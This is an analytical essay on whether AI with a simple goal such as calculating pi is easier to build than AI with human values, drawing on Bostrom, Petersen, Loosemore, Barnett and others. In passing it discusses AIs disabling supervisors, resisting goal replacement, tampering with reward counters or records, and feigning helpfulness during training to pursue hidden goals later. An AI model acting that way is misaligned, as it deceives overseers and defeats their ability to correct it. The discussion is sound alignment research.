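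Armstrong thought that human goals are the easiest for us to understand, and therefore the easiest to try to put into an AI. He expected that people could give most human goals to the first generation of human-level AIs. To get a paperclip maximizer from a human-like AI, he suggested starting with a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", though he called this more speculative. For human-like AIs, then, human goals would be easier to build in than a simple goal like maximizing paperclips.

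The supervisor works like a gun held to someone's head. The victim's final goal is to survive, but they will work hard at whatever the gunman wants. The supervisor doesn't have to be intelligent, but it must be able to tell whether its goal is being met. This gives pi an advantage over human flourishing as a goal, though Armstrong sets aside measurement difficulties in a footnote. The AI would also have a good reason to disable the supervisor. Armstrong expects that an AI anything like a human would soon adopt the supervisor's goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathize with their captors.

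If Armstrong is right, the claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build gets some support, because it needs goals to be interchangeable. But his conclusion also makes the claim less alarming. A team that could build a superintelligent pi calculator could probably build an AI with human goals too, so the claim would only be about how much extra work the AI with human goals takes. Armstrong also warns that a specific team will build the first AIs, using specific methods that will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. Knowing the full range of possible goals therefore doesn't help much in predicting which of them that team will choose.

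*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) rejects the idea that goals are separate from intelligence. It argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning when he defends the orthogonality thesis, but to mean all human cognitive abilities when he describes how a superintelligence could overpower people. Those abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own goals. On this view, an agent that did all of this well would be extremely unlikely to keep caring only about paperclips.

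A commenter replied that plenty of people who understood literature, reasoned well about ethics and got along with others have wanted terrible things. This is true, but those people also had ordinary human desires, so they are poor evidence for a mind with a single strange desire. A better reply is that an AI could learn to discuss moral dilemmas because this helps it persuade people. Armstrong also argues from an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the Oracle what each of its possible actions would lead to, and choose the one that served its goal best. Together the two machines would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks that a superintelligence couldn't care only about pi therefore has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why it would refuse to answer.

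### Does a longer goal take more work?

A program that prints digits of pi is short and easy to write today because mathematicians have already found a formula as good as the one it uses, which took them about two thousand years. In the third century BC, Archimedes drew polygons with 96 sides inside and outside a circle, and showed that pi lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7. Ludolph van Ceulen, who died in 1610, spent much of his life using polygons to reach 35 decimal places. In 1706, Machin calculated 100 places with a formula that fits on one line.

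A goal can also be short and hard to choose. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa once had to decide whether to stay at Columbia University or move to Harvard. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, imagines how Raiffa and his wife might have scored the two universities, and shows that the answer depends on how much weight they give to research, comfort and culture:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
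|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Anyone can type three weights in seconds, but finding the right ones could take months. The real Raiffas scored and weighed ten objectives. They then treated the result as decided, without formally committing to it, and waited a week to see how they slept.

Long descriptions can be easy to supply if somebody already has a copy. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no short description, but a computer can copy it in a fraction of a second. A machine can also work out many details that nobody wrote down. Petersen gives the example of AlphaZero, a program whose makers gave it only the rules of chess. Within a few hours of playing against itself, it had learned to value its queen more than its knights.

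AlphaZero learned this as a means to winning, the final goal its makers had given it. It could learn quickly because every game ended with a definite result. Digits of pi are just as easy to check, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a machine has understood human flourishing.

So the length of a goal is a poor measure of the work needed to give it to a machine. It matters more whether the builders know what to specify, can copy it from somewhere, and can check the result. Calculating digits of pi is still an easier goal than human values in all three respects, but so is a high exam score or a large bank balance, which a program can also read as a number.

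### When would the saving decide a race?

In the simplest case, the cost of an AI is a sum:

total cost = cost of the intelligence + cost of the goal

Even if a simple goal saves only a small part of this total, the saving can decide a race, because a small lead is enough to win.

As an invented example, suppose that every team is equally likely to need any length of time from 10 to 20 years to build the intelligence. One careful team insists on human values, which adds d years more than a simple goal would. It has n careless rivals, all of which settle for the simple goal. For values of d up to 10, the careful team's chance of finishing first is

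P = (1 − d/10)^(n+1) / (n + 1)

| Extra time for human values | Chance against one careless rival | Chance against nine careless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| Five weeks (0.1 years) | 49% | 9% |
| One year | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Five years | 12.5% | 0.01% |

Five extra weeks hardly change the careful team's chance of winning. An extra year is only about 6% of the team's average total of 16 years, but it cuts the team's chance of beating nine rivals by almost two thirds. With five extra years, the team beats nine rivals in about one of every 10,000 races.

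The extra time matters less when the teams are likely to finish far apart. If building the intelligence could take anywhere from 10 to 110 years, a careful team that needs an extra year would have a 49% chance of beating one rival, instead of 40.5%. To decide whether the saving is negligible, we therefore have to compare it with both the likely gap between the teams and the length of the whole project.

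The sum also assumes that a team finishes the intelligence before it starts on the goal. If the intelligence takes 12 years and the goal takes 8, a team with enough people to work on both at once finishes in 12 years instead of 20. Giving the AI human values then adds expense but no delay. This works only if the team can develop the goal without testing it on the finished AI.

Careful developers may also have an easier task than Bostrom's comparison suggests. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued to the limit. That leaves more room for error in what the AI wants. If this is right, the delay in the example should be the time it takes to make an AI follow instructions safely, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to specify human values.

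### Who would want a machine that calculates pi?

In the comments on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel, a reader argued that projects with silly goals won't attract funding, and that projects offering useful services will probably overtake them. Computing more digits of pi, for example, makes nobody a profit. If someone did build a machine with such a goal, its makers or the government might shut it down.

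But investors can see a machine's behavior more easily than its final goal. Another commenter mocked the paperclip story by imagining an AI whose researchers ask it for paperclips. It gives them a cure for cancer so that they can afford to buy it a nanotechnology company, and when they ask why paperclips require all this, it tells them to trust it. Instrumental convergence makes part of this plausible, though. A superintelligence with a useless final goal might still earn its owners a great deal, at least for a while, if it pursued money to buy more computers.

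Somebody would still have to give the machine its goal. A team might use calculating digits of pi as a placeholder goal while testing a planner. This would be a sensible choice because the testers could check the output. The danger is that the planner might become able to resist having its goal replaced before the team replaces it. In this scenario, the ease of specifying a simple goal matters in the way Bostrom's argument requires, but the team would also have to let an experimental planner grow very powerful without changing its goal.

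Developers have a much stronger motive to give an AI a proxy goal than to have it calculate digits of pi. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what they want. Someone in the thread about funding also suggested that the future might hold "a universe full of money, extraordinary stock prices, or high national security" instead of paperclips. For example, a company could tell an AI to raise the company's bank balance. The goal looks useful from the start, and a program can read the balance as easily as it can count digits. But the AI might raise it by fraud or by altering the bank's records.

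A team could also make a mistake while trying to install a complicated goal. Armstrong points out that programmers often put in exactly the goals they intended, and realize only later that these weren't the goals they wanted. A long specification probably gives them more chances to make mistakes, but the resulting goal need not be simple.

The assumption that developers take the easiest route is therefore too simple. A business or a government wants the easiest route to a machine that does something for it, so it would not build one to calculate pi except as a test or by accident. It could still build one to increase a bank balance, and might believe that this was a responsible choice.

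### Would learning a complex goal make an AI ethical?

Petersen's 2016 paper argues that a superintelligence with a complex goal might turn out to be ethical. The argument starts from Bostrom's own view that nobody can write such a goal in advance, so the AI has to learn it.

Petersen explains why learning a final goal seems impossible. If an AI changes its goal because the goal fails to meet some other standard, then that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. He answers that an AI can start with a vague goal and make it more precise by looking for the version that best fits its other aims and what it knows. He compares this to Scrooge, who might always have wanted to be happy but was wrong about what happiness consisted of.

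A coherent agent can't ignore what it will want later. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books surgery for a Tuesday and refuses the anesthetic to save money. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care and will cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent would avoid this conflict with itself by treating its future self's goals as its own.

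Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between a program's future self and its descendant, because programs can be copied, split and merged. An AI that expects its descendants to carry on its goals should therefore also see itself as carrying on its makers' goals. A paperclip maximizer that is still working out what counts as a paperclip would then consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Its designers' goals are also connected with other people's, and an AI that tried to reconcile them all would be doing something very close to ethics.

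The weakest step is the inference from future goals to the designers' goals. An agent makes descendants to get what it wants, but this gives the descendants no reason to want what their makers wanted. Petersen's 2020 paper contains a good counterexample, though he uses it for another purpose. People evolved to find eating, sex and caring for children rewarding, which on average led them to reproduce. They have found ways to enjoy some of these rewards without reproducing, and learning about evolution doesn't make them feel that they should have more children.

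Petersen put the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and later called the comfort in his argument "pretty cold". He accepted that the argument doesn't cover simple goals. If programmers could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing to learn about its goal and no reason to consult anyone else's goals. He was inclined to think that a superintelligence with such a goal might be impossible, because having so many possible ways to pursue the goal might make the goal itself complex, but he didn't rely on this.

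His argument therefore makes it more important whether an AI with a simple goal is easier to build. If complex goals tended to make an AI ethical, most of the danger would come from simple ones, so it would matter greatly whether developers were likely to choose them. In 2020 he wrote that giving a superintelligence a vague goal seems unwise, but that giving it a precise one must be even worse.

### Would an AI notice that its goal was a mistake?

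Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought that a superintelligence would correct a badly chosen goal. His 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses an AI that is told to maximize human pleasure and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The AI goes ahead even though its programmers protest that they never meant this.

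Loosemore finds this AI incoherent. A superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its reasoning can go wrong and that its design may contain errors. The programmers' protest is strong evidence of such an error. To ignore the protest, the AI would have to act as if its conclusions could never be wrong, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", while knowing that they can be. He expects that an AI built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

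This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that wants to know what makes people happy but refuses to learn from them. But as Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard, an AI can understand a mistake without caring about it. An AI built to calculate pi could accept that its programmers had made a terrible mistake in giving it that goal, and it would change the goal only if it already cared about what they had intended.

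Loosemore suggests that programmers could supply this concern with code that compares the AI's goals with their intentions. Yudkowsky had considered such code and objected that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire them before asking. A rule to ask first does differ from a goal of getting approval, but the builders still have to write the rule so that the AI can't meet it in some unintended way, and a careless team might leave it out. Loosemore's proposal could make an AI safer, but it adds the kind of work that, according to the ease claim, people will skip.

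Loosemore's other argument weakens the claim that a simple goal is easier to build more than his first does, because it concerns how people will build AI. He thinks the frightening stories about AI assume a machine that reasons with explicit statements and maximizes an explicit utility function. His alternative is a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its motives would also be spread through the whole system. Loosemore counted about seven billion people as working examples of this kind of intelligence, and no machines of the explicit kind that came close to human intelligence.

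If an AI worked like a human brain, a programmer couldn't give it the goal of calculating pi by adding one line of code. The builders would have to find a way to make that goal outweigh thousands of other constraints, and a machine whose only goal was calculating pi might take more work to build than one with a mixture of motives. However, the example of human brains doesn't prove that engineers will build AI the same way.

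## How much depends on programmers writing the goal?

The classical picture assumes that a finished AI contains an explicit rule for scoring outcomes and that programmers write that rule. The first assumption could be true without the second, because an AI could learn the rule from examples. A rule learned from a billion examples might be longer than any program a person has ever typed, but its length would have added almost no work for the builders.

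A short goal saves writing only if someone has to write the goal. The claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build therefore depends more on who supplies the goal than on whether the AI has one.

### What did the early authors assume?

Most of the writers behind the claim expected an advanced AI to have an explicit utility function, but hardly any expected people to write human values into it by hand.

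Muehlhauser and Helm are the clearest about the kind of machine they mean. In a footnote, they describe a future design with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", unlike the reinforcement-learning agents of their day, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward. They don't say who fills in the function. Their genie recognizes only precise specifications, which suggests a programmer writing rules. But for the design they cite, among others, Dewey's paper on agents that learn what to value, and their own proposal is to work out what people would want on reflection. They also leave out AI copied from human brains, which might have human motives from the start.

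Yudkowsky planned from the beginning for an AI to learn its values, in both his 2001 book and his 2004 proposal. He later wrote as if one could put any utility function into a machine, but mainly to explain where a machine with a given goal would steer the future.

Omohundro meant his argument to cover AI of any design, including neural networks, and expected the AI itself to make its goal explicit. In his 2008 talk, he mentioned describing a goal directly, but only for simple cases such as chess.

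Soares says just as explicitly that people can't write down valuable goals. He compares the problem to recognizing cats in a video. Nobody can write a rule that identifies a cat, but people can build a system that learns to identify one from labeled examples. The AI he imagines has a model of the world and a method for rating outcomes, and the examples change the ratings.

| Author | Where the AI's values come from | What the finished AI contains |
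|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Programmers' answers to the AI's questions | A tangle of memories and learned concepts |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | The AI's estimate of what people would want | A procedure for extrapolating wishes |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Whatever method the builders use | A utility function that the AI has made explicit |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | What people would want on reflection | A utility function over states of affairs |
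| Soares, 2015 | Examples that people have labeled | A world model and a rating for each outcome |

The worry about carelessness also applied to programs whose goals weren't written by hand. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Minsky's 1984 warning about programs that make themselves more powerful by "self-evolving methods". He thought the slightest accident of careless design might lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. He also doubted that people have clear wishes to give them, since "our goals themselves are ambiguous".

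### Bostrom's other ways to install a goal

Bostrom's remarks about simple goals stand out because they are partly about what is easier to code. Yet in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on installing goals, he treats coding as only one method among several. *Superintelligence 20* summarizes five of them and leaves a sixth, value learning, for the following week's session. Bostrom doesn't ask how much each method would favor pi, but the answers seem to differ a good deal:

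| Method | What the builders supply | Does it help that pi is simple? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | Code that defines the goal | Yes, a lot |
| Evolutionary selection | A test that decides which programs survive | Somewhat, because a program can run the test |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward signal | Somewhat, for the same reason |
| Associative value accretion | Machinery that picks up values from experience, as people seem to do | Probably not |
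| Motivational scaffolding | A temporary goal, then a replacement once the AI has better concepts | Yes, for the temporary goal |
| Value learning | A way for the AI to find out what people value | Very little |

In motivational scaffolding, builders give an AI a simple goal to keep it working while it learns about the world. The goal is a placeholder, much like one used to test a planner, and the AI might likewise resist having it replaced.

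Associative value accretion fits the classical picture worst. People's values change as they grow up, and people don't usually try to stop this. One participant in the session noted that Bostrom explains this partly by saying that humans aren't well described as utility maximizers, and asked why anyone should assume that an AI would be. Others suggested that people might be special because, for example, they can't easily edit their own minds and tend to underestimate how much their values will change. An AI that its designers understood well might have fewer of these limitations.

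So Bostrom did not believe that programmers would have to write every AI's goal. But in chapter 7 he supports the claim about simple goals by comparing a program that counts digits with one that measures human flourishing, and that comparison applies directly only to the top row of the table.

### What changes when developers train a system?

A neural network's behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers choose the training data and a training signal, which scores the network's output. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. Developers write the scoring rule but not the parameters, and none of the parameters are set aside for specifying a goal.

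It is tempting to treat the scoring rule as the goal. Suppose a team rewards a network for each correct digit of pi it produces. The rule might fit on one line, but several motives would earn full marks in training:

| What the AI might come to want | In training | With more power |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digits to exist | Produces digits | Builds more computers to calculate pi |
| A high reading on the scorer's counter | Produces digits | Changes the counter |
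| Approval from its trainers | Produces digits | Does whatever wins approval |
| To finish each task quickly | Produces digits | Looks for tasks that end sooner |

The training record looks the same in all four cases, and it would look the same if the network had no motive and simply calculated digits when asked. Bostrom's remark that simple goals are easier for an AI to learn is therefore much more plausible as a claim about learning the task than about acquiring the motive.

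A short rule can produce something complicated, as evolution's pressure to reproduce led to people's many desires. Soares gives a smaller example from engineering. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best, to develop a circuit that oscillates. The winning design used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Nobody would have predicted the radio from reading the short test used to select the designs.

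A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar point about machines that learn nearly everything from experience. Such a machine could have any utility function in theory, but its builders couldn't program one in directly. They would have to supply a rough initial version and then train the machine "in just the right way". The commenter still thought somebody could probably build one that made paperclips, since evolution had produced humans who roughly pursue the goal of reproducing. For such machines, the range of possible goals is as wide as Bostrom thought, but the difficulty of giving a machine a particular goal no longer depends much on how short the goal's description is.

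### Does learning from people favor human goals?

In the comments on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel, one reader argued that Goertzel was right about the kind of AI he was building. Its goals would come largely from training, during which it would also absorb human culture, including people's idea of what makes a goal stupid. The reader concluded that orthogonality "dissolves" once we specify the kind of intelligence, because an AI that reaches the level of a human adult by absorbing human culture would be more likely to end up with some goals than others.

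The reader overstates the case against orthogonality, which is only a claim about what is possible. But the objection is a good one against the claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build. If the easiest way to make an AI intelligent is to have it learn from people, it may also pick up some human concerns, and a builder who wanted an AI that cared only about pi would have to remove them.

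Later critics applied the point to modern machine learning. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, argued in a 2020 interview that the classic arguments treat making a system capable and giving it a goal as separate processes, while in practice developers do both at once. For example, a team training a robot to clean houses can't make the robot capable first and choose its task afterward. If the training signal is bad enough, the robot never learns to clean.

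This weakens the story in which a hurried programmer gets a powerful planner working and then gives it whatever goal is handy. Carelessness is still dangerous, because a training signal can be good enough to make a system capable without determining its motives, as in the pi example. Some defenders of the older arguments have accepted that orthogonality and instrumental convergence need an extra premise about how people will develop AI.

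The supply of training data also affects which goals are easy to give an AI. People have written a great deal about kindness, fairness and grief, and almost nothing that shows an agent giving up everything else for digits of pi. The digits are easy to generate, but they only provide examples of the task and don't show an agent that cares about nothing else. In a later online discussion of orthogonality, a critic argued that some goals are much harder to instill than others because the relevant data are harder to find. A defender of the thesis agreed that a goal is harder to instill if the available data don't specify it well.

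### Goals in plain English

Ernest Davis, the critic in *Superintelligence 20* who thought ethics was one of AI's easier problems, suggested a way to give a superintelligence minimal moral standards. Its makers would name some admirable dead people whose biographies the AI had read and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He chose the dead so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences. A reader objected that it could rewrite the biographies instead. Another replied that the AI wouldn't do this if it cared about the people themselves and not about the books.

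Davis admitted that his plan was impossible without an AI that understood a great deal. Large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text, have since made it possible to give a machine instructions like his. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, discuss systems that repeatedly call a language model to carry out different mental tasks, such as planning. The goal of such a language agent is ordinary text that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that we can predict the agent's behavior much as we predict people's, from its beliefs and desires.

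They think language agents help with three problems: training signals that don't capture what developers want, goals that carry over wrongly to new situations, and systems nobody can interpret. They estimate that, if people develop human-level AI, the rise of language agents should cut the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by about a factor of ten.

A language agent again has a written goal, but a simple goal is no longer easier to write than one about human values. "Calculate digits of pi" has 22 characters and "help people live well" has 21, and in both cases the language model supplies what the words leave out.

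A model that has learned to do what people mean will assume that someone who asks it to "calculate digits of pi" doesn't want to lose their house, their savings or the planet as a result. Typing the instruction therefore doesn't create Bostrom's pi calculator, whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. To create that, someone would have to change the model so that it stopped inferring these unstated conditions.

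The text in the slot may not be the agent's final goal, though. The underlying model's trained tendencies determine how it interprets the text and when it ignores it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is strongest if the model reliably pursues the written goal. If it doesn't, people who read that goal could be wrongly reassured about what the agent will do.

### What did GPT-4 show about the old argument?

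In October 2023, a dispute began over whether language models had refuted part of the case Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that spring, answered ordinary moral questions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) said that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's organization, should now think the problem somewhat easier than they had.

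Barnett separated three things that people often run together:

- An AI understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of.
- People have specified human values if they have a function they can use to score any outcome.
- An AI cares about human values if they guide what it does.

He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that GPT-4 didn't show that an AI would care about them. His argument was about specifying those values. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. He expected later models to judge outcomes well enough to serve as the function that MIRI had thought would be hard to get.

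Barnett looked through old talks and papers for evidence of what MIRI had thought. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and explained that Mickey's instruction left out many other things he cared about. Soares then drew a diagram with separate arrows for learning the right objective and for making the AI pursue it, and marked both as areas of critical work. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both parts to be hard.

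In the comments, Yudkowsky distinguished between understanding and caring, as he does in his 2024 note on the Outcome Pump essay. He added that it would be difficult to get even a single bit into an AI's *preferences*. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

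Yudkowsky's side and Barnett were partly arguing about different meanings of "human values". Barnett meant the judgments ordinary people make when asked. Yudkowsky's side often meant what people would want if they knew much more and had thought much longer. GPT-4 could supply the ordinary judgments, as could a person picked at random, but neither would be a very reliable source on what humanity would conclude after a thousand years of reflection.

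Soares objected that the hard part had always been finding something that stays good when a powerful optimizer maximizes it, not answering moral questions well. Suppose one plan in every million is terrible but gets a perfect score from a language model. An assistant that considers 10 plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering such a plan, while a planner that searches 10 billion will find about 10,000. Since the planner chooses the plan with the highest score, it is likely to pick a terrible one unless plans that deserve a perfect score are more common.

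In 2014 nobody could write Bostrom's program for measuring human flourishing. A programmer can now write something like it in a few lines, by describing a situation to a language model and asking for a score. But Bostrom asked for a program that "reliably measures" flourishing, and a score that works for everyday plans may not be reliable when a superintelligence searches for ways to raise it.

One commenter mocked the idea that a short program that asks GPT-4 what is good could solve the problem, saying that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. Another commenter replied that a language model inside an AI would be much more useful than a stranger on the phone, because it would share the AI's knowledge of the situation and keep up with its thinking. That is a fair answer about information, but it doesn't explain how builders would make the AI act on the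 advice.

### Did understanding arrive in time?

Barnett suspected that MIRI thought specification was hard partly because it expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became extremely powerful. In 2010, someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky called this well said. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, later acknowledged that they hadn't predicted AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

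Bostrom feared that an AI would grasp human values only once it could resist a change of goal, but language models could represent many human values while developers could still retrain them. Soares granted that one version of the worry, about a mathematically simple seed AI that develops with very little exposure to humanity, doesn't apply to language models. A goal like calculating digits of pi has the clearest advantage over human values in that kind of seed AI.

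A year later, Barnett restated his argument more simply. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, perhaps in a language such as Python, and expected the AI to pursue it so literally that it would be dangerous. Language models mostly follow instructions as users intend, so he thought the old worry was misguided when applied to them. One reviewer agreed that views had changed but complained that the discussion had been defensive. Another called the post extremely important but not well executed, because it had provoked an argument without settling why some researchers consider alignment so much harder than others do.

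Barnett has the better case about specification, since MIRI's own texts describe it as a difficult problem. He acknowledges that he hasn't shown it is now easy to give an AI human values as its final goal. Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference remains sound, but one commenter asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts what people prefer and doesn't, in some sense, prefer it too. The distinction alone can't settle that question, because good behavior is compatible with both.

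The dispute also suggests that a simple goal might save little work. Barnett roughly summarized MIRI's position as being that getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal is 99% of the problem and choosing the right values is 1%. Soares put choosing something worth pursuing at less than 20%. On these figures, a team that settled for pi as the goal would avoid at most 1% or 20% of the alignment work, and a smaller share of the whole project. In *Superintelligence 20*, by contrast, a participant had thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in deciding what people want and stating it formally. If so, settling for pi would avoid almost all of the difficulty.

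### Could training itself prefer simple goals?

Another participant in the 2023 dispute described how simplicity might matter even if nobody writes the goal. Gradient descent seems to favor simple solutions among those that fit the data. An AI with a good model of the world already contains concepts of people, computers and numbers, so a goal's simplicity depends on how much more it takes to specify one of these concepts as the goal.

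Suppose it takes 20 more bits to point to digits of pi and 30 to point to human values, and that each extra bit makes a goal half as likely to come out of training. Pi is then favored by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If the AI learns more about the world, the figures might fall to 10 and 20 bits, but the ratio would stay the same. So the participant thought it wasn't enough for human values to become easier to point to as models improve, because other goals become easier to point to as well.

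The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The participant thought that predicting text might itself be a fairly easy goal to point to, and easier than human values.

Training also rules out goals that lead to bad scores. If users ask a network for help and it recites digits of pi, gradient descent will change it. An AI that wanted only to calculate pi could get through training if it understood its situation well enough to be helpful now so that it could calculate pi later. The participant argued that any long-term goal could survive in this way, which leaves a very large number of candidates. Calculating pi would be only one of them, and nothing would favor it except that it is short. An AI that wants to help may also be a simpler solution than one that works out, in each case, why it should pretend to.

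This argument is the best way to defend the claim about simple goals when programmers don't write the goal by hand, but it changes the claim. The builders don't choose pi as the goal, so its simplicity saves them no effort. The claim becomes a prediction about which motives training tends to produce, and whether it is right depends on facts about neural networks that Bostrom's comparison of two short programs doesn't cover.

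### What do Yudkowsky and Soares expect now?

In *Orthogonality*, an online note to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that any way of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instill than others. They think the only preferences that are disproportionately easy to instill with gradient descent are "complex, weird, and unintended".

*Instrumental Convergence* predicts that current methods can lead to a very wide variety of final goals that researchers can't easily predict or shape, so developers would end up with a goal that nobody could have stated in advance. This is close to the opposite of Bostrom's claim that a careless team would end up with a goal that was easy to state. A superintelligence that makes tiny titanium cubes still appears as an example, but only to show that such a mind is possible.

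They do not think human values are easy to get either. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI that has picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant everyone's wishes with no safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the morals of the 2020s forever, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. They use these cases to illustrate the many ways an AI could care about people slightly wrongly.

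In a footnote, however, they limit how much the complexity of human values adds to the difficulty. Builders wouldn't have to list and weigh every desire, because they could try to make the AI care about whatever people are trying to do. Giving an AI human values can therefore be no harder than getting it to adopt that goal, which they still consider out of reach with current methods. They add that in practice it is much more important to build an AI that lets people correct it, a problem that would also arise with an AI that cares only about pi.

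*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists strange behavior by language models as evidence that their motives are alien. Conversations between several models drift into gibberish, and a model may describe an invented vacation with an ex-wife. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models rated as delightful. These cases show that language models don't work like human minds, but they are weaker evidence about the models' motives. For instance, one would expect a system that imitates human writing to invent such a vacation, whatever its motives.

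The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Evolution couldn't turn genetic fitness into a motive for our ancestors because they had no concept of it. A language model, however, learns human moral concepts before developers train it to act as an assistant, so its motives could at least be about those concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also argues that if the good behavior of today's systems comes from a tangle of strange drives, similar tangles might produce equally good behavior in more powerful systems. The essay accepts that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new case.

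### Which readings survive training?

A simple goal is still easier to write down than human values, since a definition of the digits of pi is much shorter than any definition of human flourishing. It is also easier to check in training. A program can score a billion digits without human help, while people have to judge whether advice was kind, or train another model to judge it. But writing down a goal and scoring outputs against it are no longer the same as choosing the AI's goal. And when a language model interprets the instructions, telling it to help people takes no more words than telling it to calculate pi.

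The claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build does not hold as a general rule. It assumed that two machines could be identical except for the code that states the goal. A developer who starts with a language model gets a rough version of human judgment along with the intelligence. Nobody has shown how to turn such a model into a mind that cares only about digits, or into one that reliably has human values as its final goal. Both may well be hard for mostly the same reason, with the length of the goal contributing very little.

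The prediction that an AI with a simple goal will come first loses most of its support if programmers don't write the goal, because it relied on a hurried programmer picking the goal with the shortest code. A hurried developer now picks whatever training signal is easy to obtain and makes the system useful. The resulting AI could care about its score, a fairly simple goal, or about a mixture of things that happened to go along with high scores. A developer as careless as Bostrom's programmer could end up with either and not know which.
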